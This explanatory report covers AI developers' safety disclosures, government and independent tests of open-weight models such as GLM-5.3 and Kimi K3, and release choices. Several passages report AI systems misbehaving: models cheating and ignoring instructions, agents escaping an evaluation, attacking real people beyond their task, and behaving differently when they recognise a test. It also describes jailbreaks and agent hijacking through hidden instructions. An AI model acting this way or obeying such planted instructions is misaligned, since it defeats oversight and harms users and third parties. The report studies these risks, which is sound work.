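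- It reports that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of dangerous biology requests on one test, against 59.2% to 95.4% for three rivals. But Meta tested its finished product, with all its safeguards, and reached the rival models through interfaces for programmers, without any extra protections in their chat products.

The report also discloses a problem that affects many safety tests, which is that a model might behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Muse Spark's output referred to possibly being in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release.

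### What xAI leaves out

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 sorts its results under abuse potential, concerning propensities (such as deception) and dual-use capabilities, meaning knowledge that could serve research or weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from two months earlier, has the same format. The approach has some merit: for Grok 4.1, xAI tested dual-use abilities with the safeguards removed and compared the results with human scores and other models. But the biology and cybersecurity results fit on two pages, and they omit a lot that Meta covers:

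- *Practical steps towards an attack.* xAI's biology tests are benchmark questions. Meta also tested real-world workflows for acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon, and had the model use biology software over many steps.
- *Images.* xAI used only the text questions from SecureBio's test, which omits the visual side of laboratory work.
- *AI research.* Meta measured how well Muse Spark could do machine-learning research, as part of assessing whether people might lose control of AI. xAI reported nothing on this.
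- *Outside testing.* Meta named the organisations that examined Muse Spark. xAI's card names none.
- *The decision.* Meta assigned a risk level and said which two executives were responsible for it. xAI did neither.

Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 on the biology tests, but xAI didn't explain whether that was acceptable or what score would have required more protection. This omission matters most because, without that explanation, outsiders would learn little about how xAI decides what to release, even from a much longer list of benchmarks.

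### What an empty cell shows

The table has almost no information for four of the nine models. As with the Index's overall scores, this gap is evidence of how little the companies disclose and doesn't prove that they ran no tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5 evidently went through some safety evaluations before release, but the company gave no details of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. Chinese law also requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and companies need not publish everything they show a regulator. However, no binding national rule in China specifically required tests for frontier risks such as biological weapons, so there is no reason to assume that these assessments covered them.

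The institute's grading scale blurs this distinction by defining an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A company's failure to disclose its testing is not enough evidence for that claim. It would be fairer to say that outsiders have no grounds for confidence, which is still a serious criticism because the companies could easily provide those grounds.

Cost is a weak excuse for companies of this size. Running a few hundred public biology questions should cost about as much as running the mathematics and programming benchmarks that developers publish to advertise their models. Z.ai already does something similar in cybersecurity, reporting that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Meta's Muse Spark scored 43.5% on the same benchmark, though the set-ups may have differed. Meta used its result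 to assess risk, while Z.ai presented its own as a measure of performance.

There is also some evidence that open-weight models have these abilities. Meta ran its tests of weapons-related workflows on three such models, which it did not name. One scored 56.3% on biological threats, compared with 50.0% for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0% on carrying out an attack. That model's developer had at least as much reason as Meta to test it for biological risk.

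### Models released since June 2026

The developers that already published detailed results have since reported more dangerous models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) could not rule out "high risk" in either field before safeguards. Less than three months earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower.

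The Index can't show whether other developers started to disclose more, because its evidence on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral stops in early June and it doesn't cover Moonshot, MiniMax, Cohere, Amazon or Nvidia. Any of them may have documented a later model more fully, so the empty cells describe disclosure only in the first half of 2026.

### METR's cheaper alternative

A company with thirty employees can't hire eleven weapons experts for every release. METR's template for developers behind the frontier starts from the idea that a weak model doesn't need that much scrutiny. A developer may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks if three conditions all hold:

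1. The model scores below set limits on tests of general ability.
2. It scores below set limits on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. It has had no special training on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

If any condition fails, a fuller set of measures takes effect. METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but gives reference scores from older models and human experts.

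Suppose a small company builds an office assistant called Tern. In the table below, the reference scores come from METR's template, but the limits and Tern's scores are invented.

| Test | Reference scores | Limit | Tern 1 | Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4o 85.7% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4o 39.0% | 30% | 16% | 24% |
| MATH (mathematics) | GPT-4o 76.6% | 70% | 61% | 68% |
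| HumanEval (short programs) | GPT-4o 91.0% | 85% | 77% | 83% |
| ProtocolQA (lab procedures, multiple choice) | Experts 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% | 50% | 41% | 54% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in lab protocols) | Experts 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| eyeballvul (software vulnerabilities) | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 40% | 29% | 37% |

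Tern 1 is below every limit and has had no special biological training, so the company can release it. The company publishes the scores with the model. It estimates how much more training compute would push a successor over a limit, and shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every few months.

Tern 2 stays below seven of the eight limits but fails the eighth, scoring 54% on ProtocolQA. That one failure is enough for the employee in charge of testing to notify the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the staff, and for the fuller measures to begin.

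If the company trained Tern 1 further on protein sequences for a drug manufacturer, all eight scores might stay low, but the new model would fail the third condition and need fuller testing. General tests could easily miss what it had learned. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes an actual life-sciences model that matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of OpenAI's biology and chemistry tests. METR warns that biological design tools may need measures beyond its template.

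For Tern 2, the fuller measures would work roughly like this:

1. The company looks for tasks that anyone making a weapon would have to complete and that Tern 2 can't do. It has to try hard to make the model succeed, with tools and fine-tuning, as an attacker who had the weights might.
2. It can also ask people with technical training, but no expertise in weapons, to do harmless tasks that need similar skills, some with the model's help and some without.
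3. A company committee and an outside organisation review the results and decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out.
4. If they can't rule out help with chemical or biological weapons, the company must protect the weights against most criminal groups and insiders. Before release, it also needs safeguards strong enough to deny attackers meaningful help. Until it has these protections, it halts development and deployment.

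The company repeats this process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. This would be a lot of work for thirty people, but as a shortcut, METR sometimes allows a developer to argue that its model lacks an ability by comparing the model's general performance with that of a fully evaluated one. Tern 2 does worse than GPT-4o on every test in the table where METR gives a GPT-4o score, so the company might have a good case.

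The template's main weakness is its age. METR suggests the frontier of early 2024 as the reference point, and Muse Spark's 87.3% on ProtocolQA is far above GPT-4o's 57.4%, even if the two companies ran the test somewhat differently. A limit based on GPT-4o is still safe, because a model of that ability is no more dangerous now than it was then. But many new general-purpose models, including some from developers well behind the frontier, would exceed it and go straight to the expensive measures, which would defeat the purpose of a cheap first stage.

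Replacing the old scores with those of today's best models would be a worse mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all treat their leading models as needing special safeguards against biological misuse, so a model could trail them by a wide margin and still be dangerous. A better reference point is the strongest model that a thorough evaluation has cleared without special safeguards. Companies might disagree about which model that is, since Gemini 3.1 Pro would qualify under Google DeepMind's judgement but probably not under Meta's standard. A cautious developer would therefore choose an older model that nobody has classed as high risk.

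Some of the tests need replacing too. A multiple-choice test on which leading models score nearly 90% can't distinguish well between them, and public questions can leak into training data. OpenAI's change to ProtocolQA is an easy way to deal with the first problem. The company removed the answer choices from 108 questions and asked models to explain in their own words how to fix the procedure. None of the models it tested matched the experts.

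## Tests of these models by governments and independent researchers

When a developer publishes little about its testing, outsiders can sometimes test the model themselves. Two government bodies do much of this work, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose latest notices use a new abbreviation for it, CAISSI. Among second-tier developers, both bodies have concentrated on Chinese makers of open-weight models, and much of their work concerns cyberattacks.

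### Why open weights make testing easier

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. The developer can't see the questions, withdraw access halfway through or change the model between tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI copied the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that a faulty set-up wasn't making the model look weak.

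Testing is harder while a model's weights are still private. CAISI and UK AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

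Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims about performance. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as US models released two months earlier. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were private, so their questions were unlikely to have leaked into DeepSeek's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but on a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

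Results from tests of downloaded weights may not apply to the developer's own hosted service, which can add filters and monitoring. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services for its GLM-5.2 report, and it warns that their results might differ, especially for safeguards. It tested the public versions of the US models with their extra protections switched on. The comparison is fair for anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker can choose the unprotected copy, but it is less useful to a business deciding between two hosted services.

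### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models did worse on almost all the tests of ability, but the biggest differences were in security.

CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests with a common type of jailbreak. R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

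CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something harmful, such as steal the user's data. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading US models. In CAISI's simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Even a developer that cared only about its customers would have a reason to prevent hijacking, because it endangers the model's own users, while jailbreaking mostly endangers other people.

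The US government presented these results as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI must also assess the state of international AI competition. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that US telephone networks later had to remove, and headed its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

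National interest seems to have influenced what CAISI tests more than what it finds. When it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English). It gave no rates for jailbreaking or hijacking, from which users could have learned more about the danger. It did report that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5.

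CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. These findings are evidence that CAISI is not just inventing bad news about China. Outsiders can download the same weights and check much of its work, except the parts that depend on private questions.

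The larger problem with CAISI's mandate is that it leaves out other countries. NIST's list of the centre's work includes no evaluations of Mistral or Cohere models. Mistral also reported no biology or chemistry tests of its own on Mistral Large 3, so outsiders know even less about that model's dangers than about those of DeepSeek's models.

### GLM-5.2 and the limits of refusal rates

By July 2026, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the results were much more mixed:

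- *Malicious hacking requests.* CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- *Building exploits.* An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building one over many steps, and GLM-5.2 never refused.
- *Sensitive biology questions.* GLM-5.2 answered more of these than the US models did and gave more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models.
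- *Hijacking.* None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model took more attempts than they did on other open-weight models, though fewer than on closed US ones.

SaferAI's results for the same model were worse. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because GLM-5.2 tends to refuse openly criminal requests but comply when the same skill is presented as technical work. A determined attacker would therefore leave out the criminal purpose.

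A high refusal rate can also be a drawback. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it couldn't finish SaferAI's hacking test. People who defend computer systems also build exploits, to find out which flaws matter, and a model that refused every such task would be of little use to them. Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted users a less restricted version. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit access in this way once the weights are public.

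Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm a model could do when it complies. R1-0528 complied with almost everything, but it scored only 35.5 on Cybench, about half GPT-5's score. GLM-5.2 refuses more but is far better at hacking, so it may well be the more dangerous of the two. The problem is worse in biology because CAISI's test checks whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model could do badly on it by confidently giving useless advice. CAISI's results therefore don't fill the gap left by developers that publish no biology tests. SaferAI did measure ability, and it put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking.

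CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. Fine-tuning can remove these refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and at least five organisations have tested it since. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Later that month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

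Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so its own models' good results are not surprising. The result for GLM-5.3 is more believable than the comparison with Anthropic's models, because it fits what CAISI and SaferAI found with GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.3 result doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between the two versions, since CAISI and Anthropic used different tests.

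Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No other openly available model had done as well in Irregular's tests. A few months earlier, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had rated the previous version about as good at hacking as three closed models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2), though less reliable. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

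In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Cheating makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a model can appear to have a skill it lacks. Such behaviour is also a risk to users, who may have asked the model to stay within limits.

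### How far behind the open-weight models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had given a gap of six to ten months. The gap matters to the institute because it gives defenders time to prepare.

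The method is simple. UK AISI gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test:

1. *Short tasks.* There were 70 of these, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and the hardest eight normally take someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.
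2. *Simulated attacks.* In the main one, called "The Last Ones", the model has to take over a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. UK AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each.

CAISI uses a more mathematical method, *item response theory*, which comes from the design of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ attempting a task of difficulty δ succeeds with probability

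p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all its results. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

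The research group Epoch AI has its own index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The table compares all these estimates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
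| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
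| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | Not specified | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well considering how differently the three organisations work. They also fit an older, more general figure in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used external data to put open models four to eight months behind. The evidence that the gap is shrinking is weaker. UK AISI's July figure rests on two models, and its headline range doesn't really cover DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the simulated attack. V4 Pro did worse on that test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. GLM-5.3, the newest model in the table, is no closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 was, though Epoch AI's index isn't directly comparable with the other tests.

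UK AISI may also have overestimated the lag. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and it gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same budget in dollars. At advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which might partly make up for V4 Pro being the weaker model.

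A lag in months also doesn't measure how different the models' abilities are. Closed models improved unusually quickly in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, but it matched only models from before that jump, reaching about step 11 of 32.

Kimi K3 did considerably better in July. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 also never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, the 41-task benchmark of building attacks on flaws in Chrome's code, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

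The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets because no one defends the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and there is a planted route to the goal. UK AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Completing The Last Ones is therefore no longer a sign that a model is at the frontier.

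### Why most tests come too late

Most government results on open-weight models appeared after the public already had the weights:

| Model | Weights released | Government results published |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

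A month is quick for a careful evaluation, and NIST's (2026) evaluation of GLM-5.2 reported results on more than a dozen benchmarks. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. The developer of a closed model could still respond to the results by blocking certain requests or withdrawing the model. Results published after a release can't prevent it, but they can still warn defenders what to expect and help businesses choose a model.

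Kimi K3's release shows that earlier testing isn't enough. Four days before the planned release, the two institutes reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed. It may have thought the risk acceptable, since the institutes also found the model well behind the best closed ones, but neither institute could make the company wait. Z.ai is the only developer in the table known to have delayed its weights for safety work, holding back GLM-5.3's for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

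Reassuring results also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, assessed leading models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. For each risk it set a "yellow line", beyond which a model needs stronger protection, and a "red line", beyond which its developer should suspend work on it or stop offering it. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking. An open-weight model has since taken over a simulated company network in UK AISI's tests. Those tests measure something different from the laboratory's lines, but it would be unwise to rely on the hacking result now.

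Outside testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, although this was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test. The pause covered most of the first month that GLM-5.3 was publicly available to download.

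## Deciding how to release a model: open weights, staged access and hosted services

How a company releases a model determines which mistakes it can correct later. Once Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, neither company could do much about the problems outside testers found.

### Which safeguards survive

In a *hosted service*, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through an app, a website or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can open the service to everyone or start with a small group of vetted users.

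| Safeguard | Hosted, open to everyone | Hosted, vetted users only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The developer runs them and can relax them for trusted users | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Possible | Easier, with fewer and better-known users | Impossible on other people's computers |
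| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them at any time | The developer can strengthen them at any time | They come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Fixes and withdrawal | Take effect for everyone | Take effect for everyone | Fixes reach only people who install them, and old copies remain |
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Limits what the model knows | Much of the benefit survives further training |
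| Terms of use | The developer can cut off people who break them | The developer can cut off people who break them | Hard to enforce |

Hosting a model doesn't make it safe, because users find jailbreaks and customers who are allowed to fine-tune it may be able to weaken its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, concedes that the difference between hosted and open-weight models is less clear in practice than in principle. But the developer of a hosted model can at least see much of the misuse and respond to it.

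When a developer publishes a model's weights, the main safeguard that goes with them is the model's trained refusals. Developers usually add these late, on top of abilities the model already has, so further training can remove the refusals and leave the abilities. This can happen by accident when a business fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Deliberately removing refusals from a very large model takes skill and computing power, but once one group has done it and published the altered version, people with no expertise can download it.

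Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable measure, because the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, one by Anthropic, and conclude that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to fix after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have mostly just hidden it, and researchers have been able to recover it.

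A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example in a document or through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

Filtering training data is probably more useful against biological weapons than against hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the data and still have a good programming assistant. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing one, and programming is one of the main reasons people want these models.

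### Who publishes weights

Several second-tier developers publish the weights of their best models, including DeepSeek (V4 Pro), Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Cohere (Command A+). Mistral is also known for open-weight models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service. xAI keeps its leading models proprietary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4.6 among the best proprietary models.

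Meta has moved from open weights towards hosting. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models, the Llama 4 series, without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own products at first and published a long safety report. Meta therefore gave much less evidence of safety for Llama 4 than for Muse Spark, even though it could withdraw Muse Spark but not the published Llama 4 weights.

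A company can publish weights and still sell hosted access. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that Moonshot can keep charging for its API and subscriptions. Hosted sales also make it cheaper to delay releasing weights, because customers can pay for the hosted version in the meantime.

Licences do little to control what people do with the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost without conditions. GLM-5.3 has its own licence. According to *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze, it follows the MIT text closely except for one clause. If a business sells access to the model and its group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause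 might lead a few giant cloud companies to add protections, but it does nothing to stop criminals who have private copies.

Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. People who upload modified versions of a model also don't reliably keep the original restrictions.

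### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Z.ai had intended some of this ability. Axios reported that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws.

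| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working exploit) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, with the longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

These are Z.ai's own figures, and the card describes the settings in enough detail for others to try to reproduce them. noze points out that the closed models' ExploitGym scores seem to come from elsewhere, because Z.ai doesn't list those models among the ones it ran on that test. The table still helps explain why Z.ai was worried. GLM-5.3 found flaws as well as the best closed models did and completed more than three times as many attacks as GLM-5.2, though fewer than either closed model.

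During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and planned to widen access later. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compared this with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access scheme for Mythos. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But customers could already use GLM-5.3 before the weights came out, through Z.ai's API and through programming subscriptions that started at $18 a month.

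The delay also didn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters compared with GLM-5.3's 753 billion. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that Z.ai had released Flash's weights while still holding back those of GLM-5.3. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it doesn't show whether Flash needed a delay too.

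Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). The model card omits the results of that evaluation, including how often the model refused, as well as the partners' names, the attacks they tried and what Z.ai changed as a result. In *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German technology site, Cornelißen (2026) concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

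Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia works with Z.ai on risk management, so he has some interest in praising the company. Even so, Z.ai's delay was an improvement on Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier.

### What two weeks could achieve

Two weeks is a normal length for outside testing, similar to what the frontier labs allow. In that time, partners could find obvious ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, and Z.ai could train the model to resist them. Partners could also start using the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

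But defenders got only a small head start. UK AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and two weeks adds only about a tenth to that gap. Z.ai's public ledger, launched with the model, listed 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which was useful, but people still have to write the fixes, test them and persuade users to install them.

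Z.ai also had no way to make the safeguards permanent. Baptista and Chen reported that these included systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only where someone chooses to run them, so only the trained refusals were certain to be released with the weights. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to prevent deliberate retraining from removing refusals. Z.ai also could not have filtered the original training data in two weeks, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and the company would have had to train a new one.

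The refusal training seems to have had some effect. On the Hugging Face discussion page for *GLM-5.3*, users started threads titled "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion". Two complaints are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Anthropic's September finding that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated tests, because refusals can easily annoy legitimate users without stopping an attacker who works around them.

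It is also unclear whether the evaluation could have changed the outcome. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the two weeks of testing and then kept to it. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only once the evaluations were complete. That may be true, but Z.ai doesn't say in the model card what result would have made it wait longer. Without such a condition, the delay gave Z.ai time to improve the model's protections but was not much of a test of whether to release it.

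### Did the weights add much danger?

Cornelißen argues that publishing the weights helped attackers less than the headlines implied. Even the most compressed version needs 217 GB of memory, and that much compression makes the model noticeably worse. Anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model.

This is a good argument about amateurs but a weaker one about organised criminals. Cornelißen's own example of suitable hardware is a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000, which could just about load a moderately compressed version. A criminal group could easily pay that and, unlike with a $20 subscription, would get a model that nobody monitors or can cut off.

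Defenders also benefit from this independence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked the work. Weeks after the break-in, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could still be right, even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and the break-in shows that hosting a model doesn't prevent every serious accident.

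There is also a political argument for open weights. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. This is a strong reason to want good open models in general, but a weaker one to publish any particular model within two weeks, since everyone would still get the weights after a longer delay.

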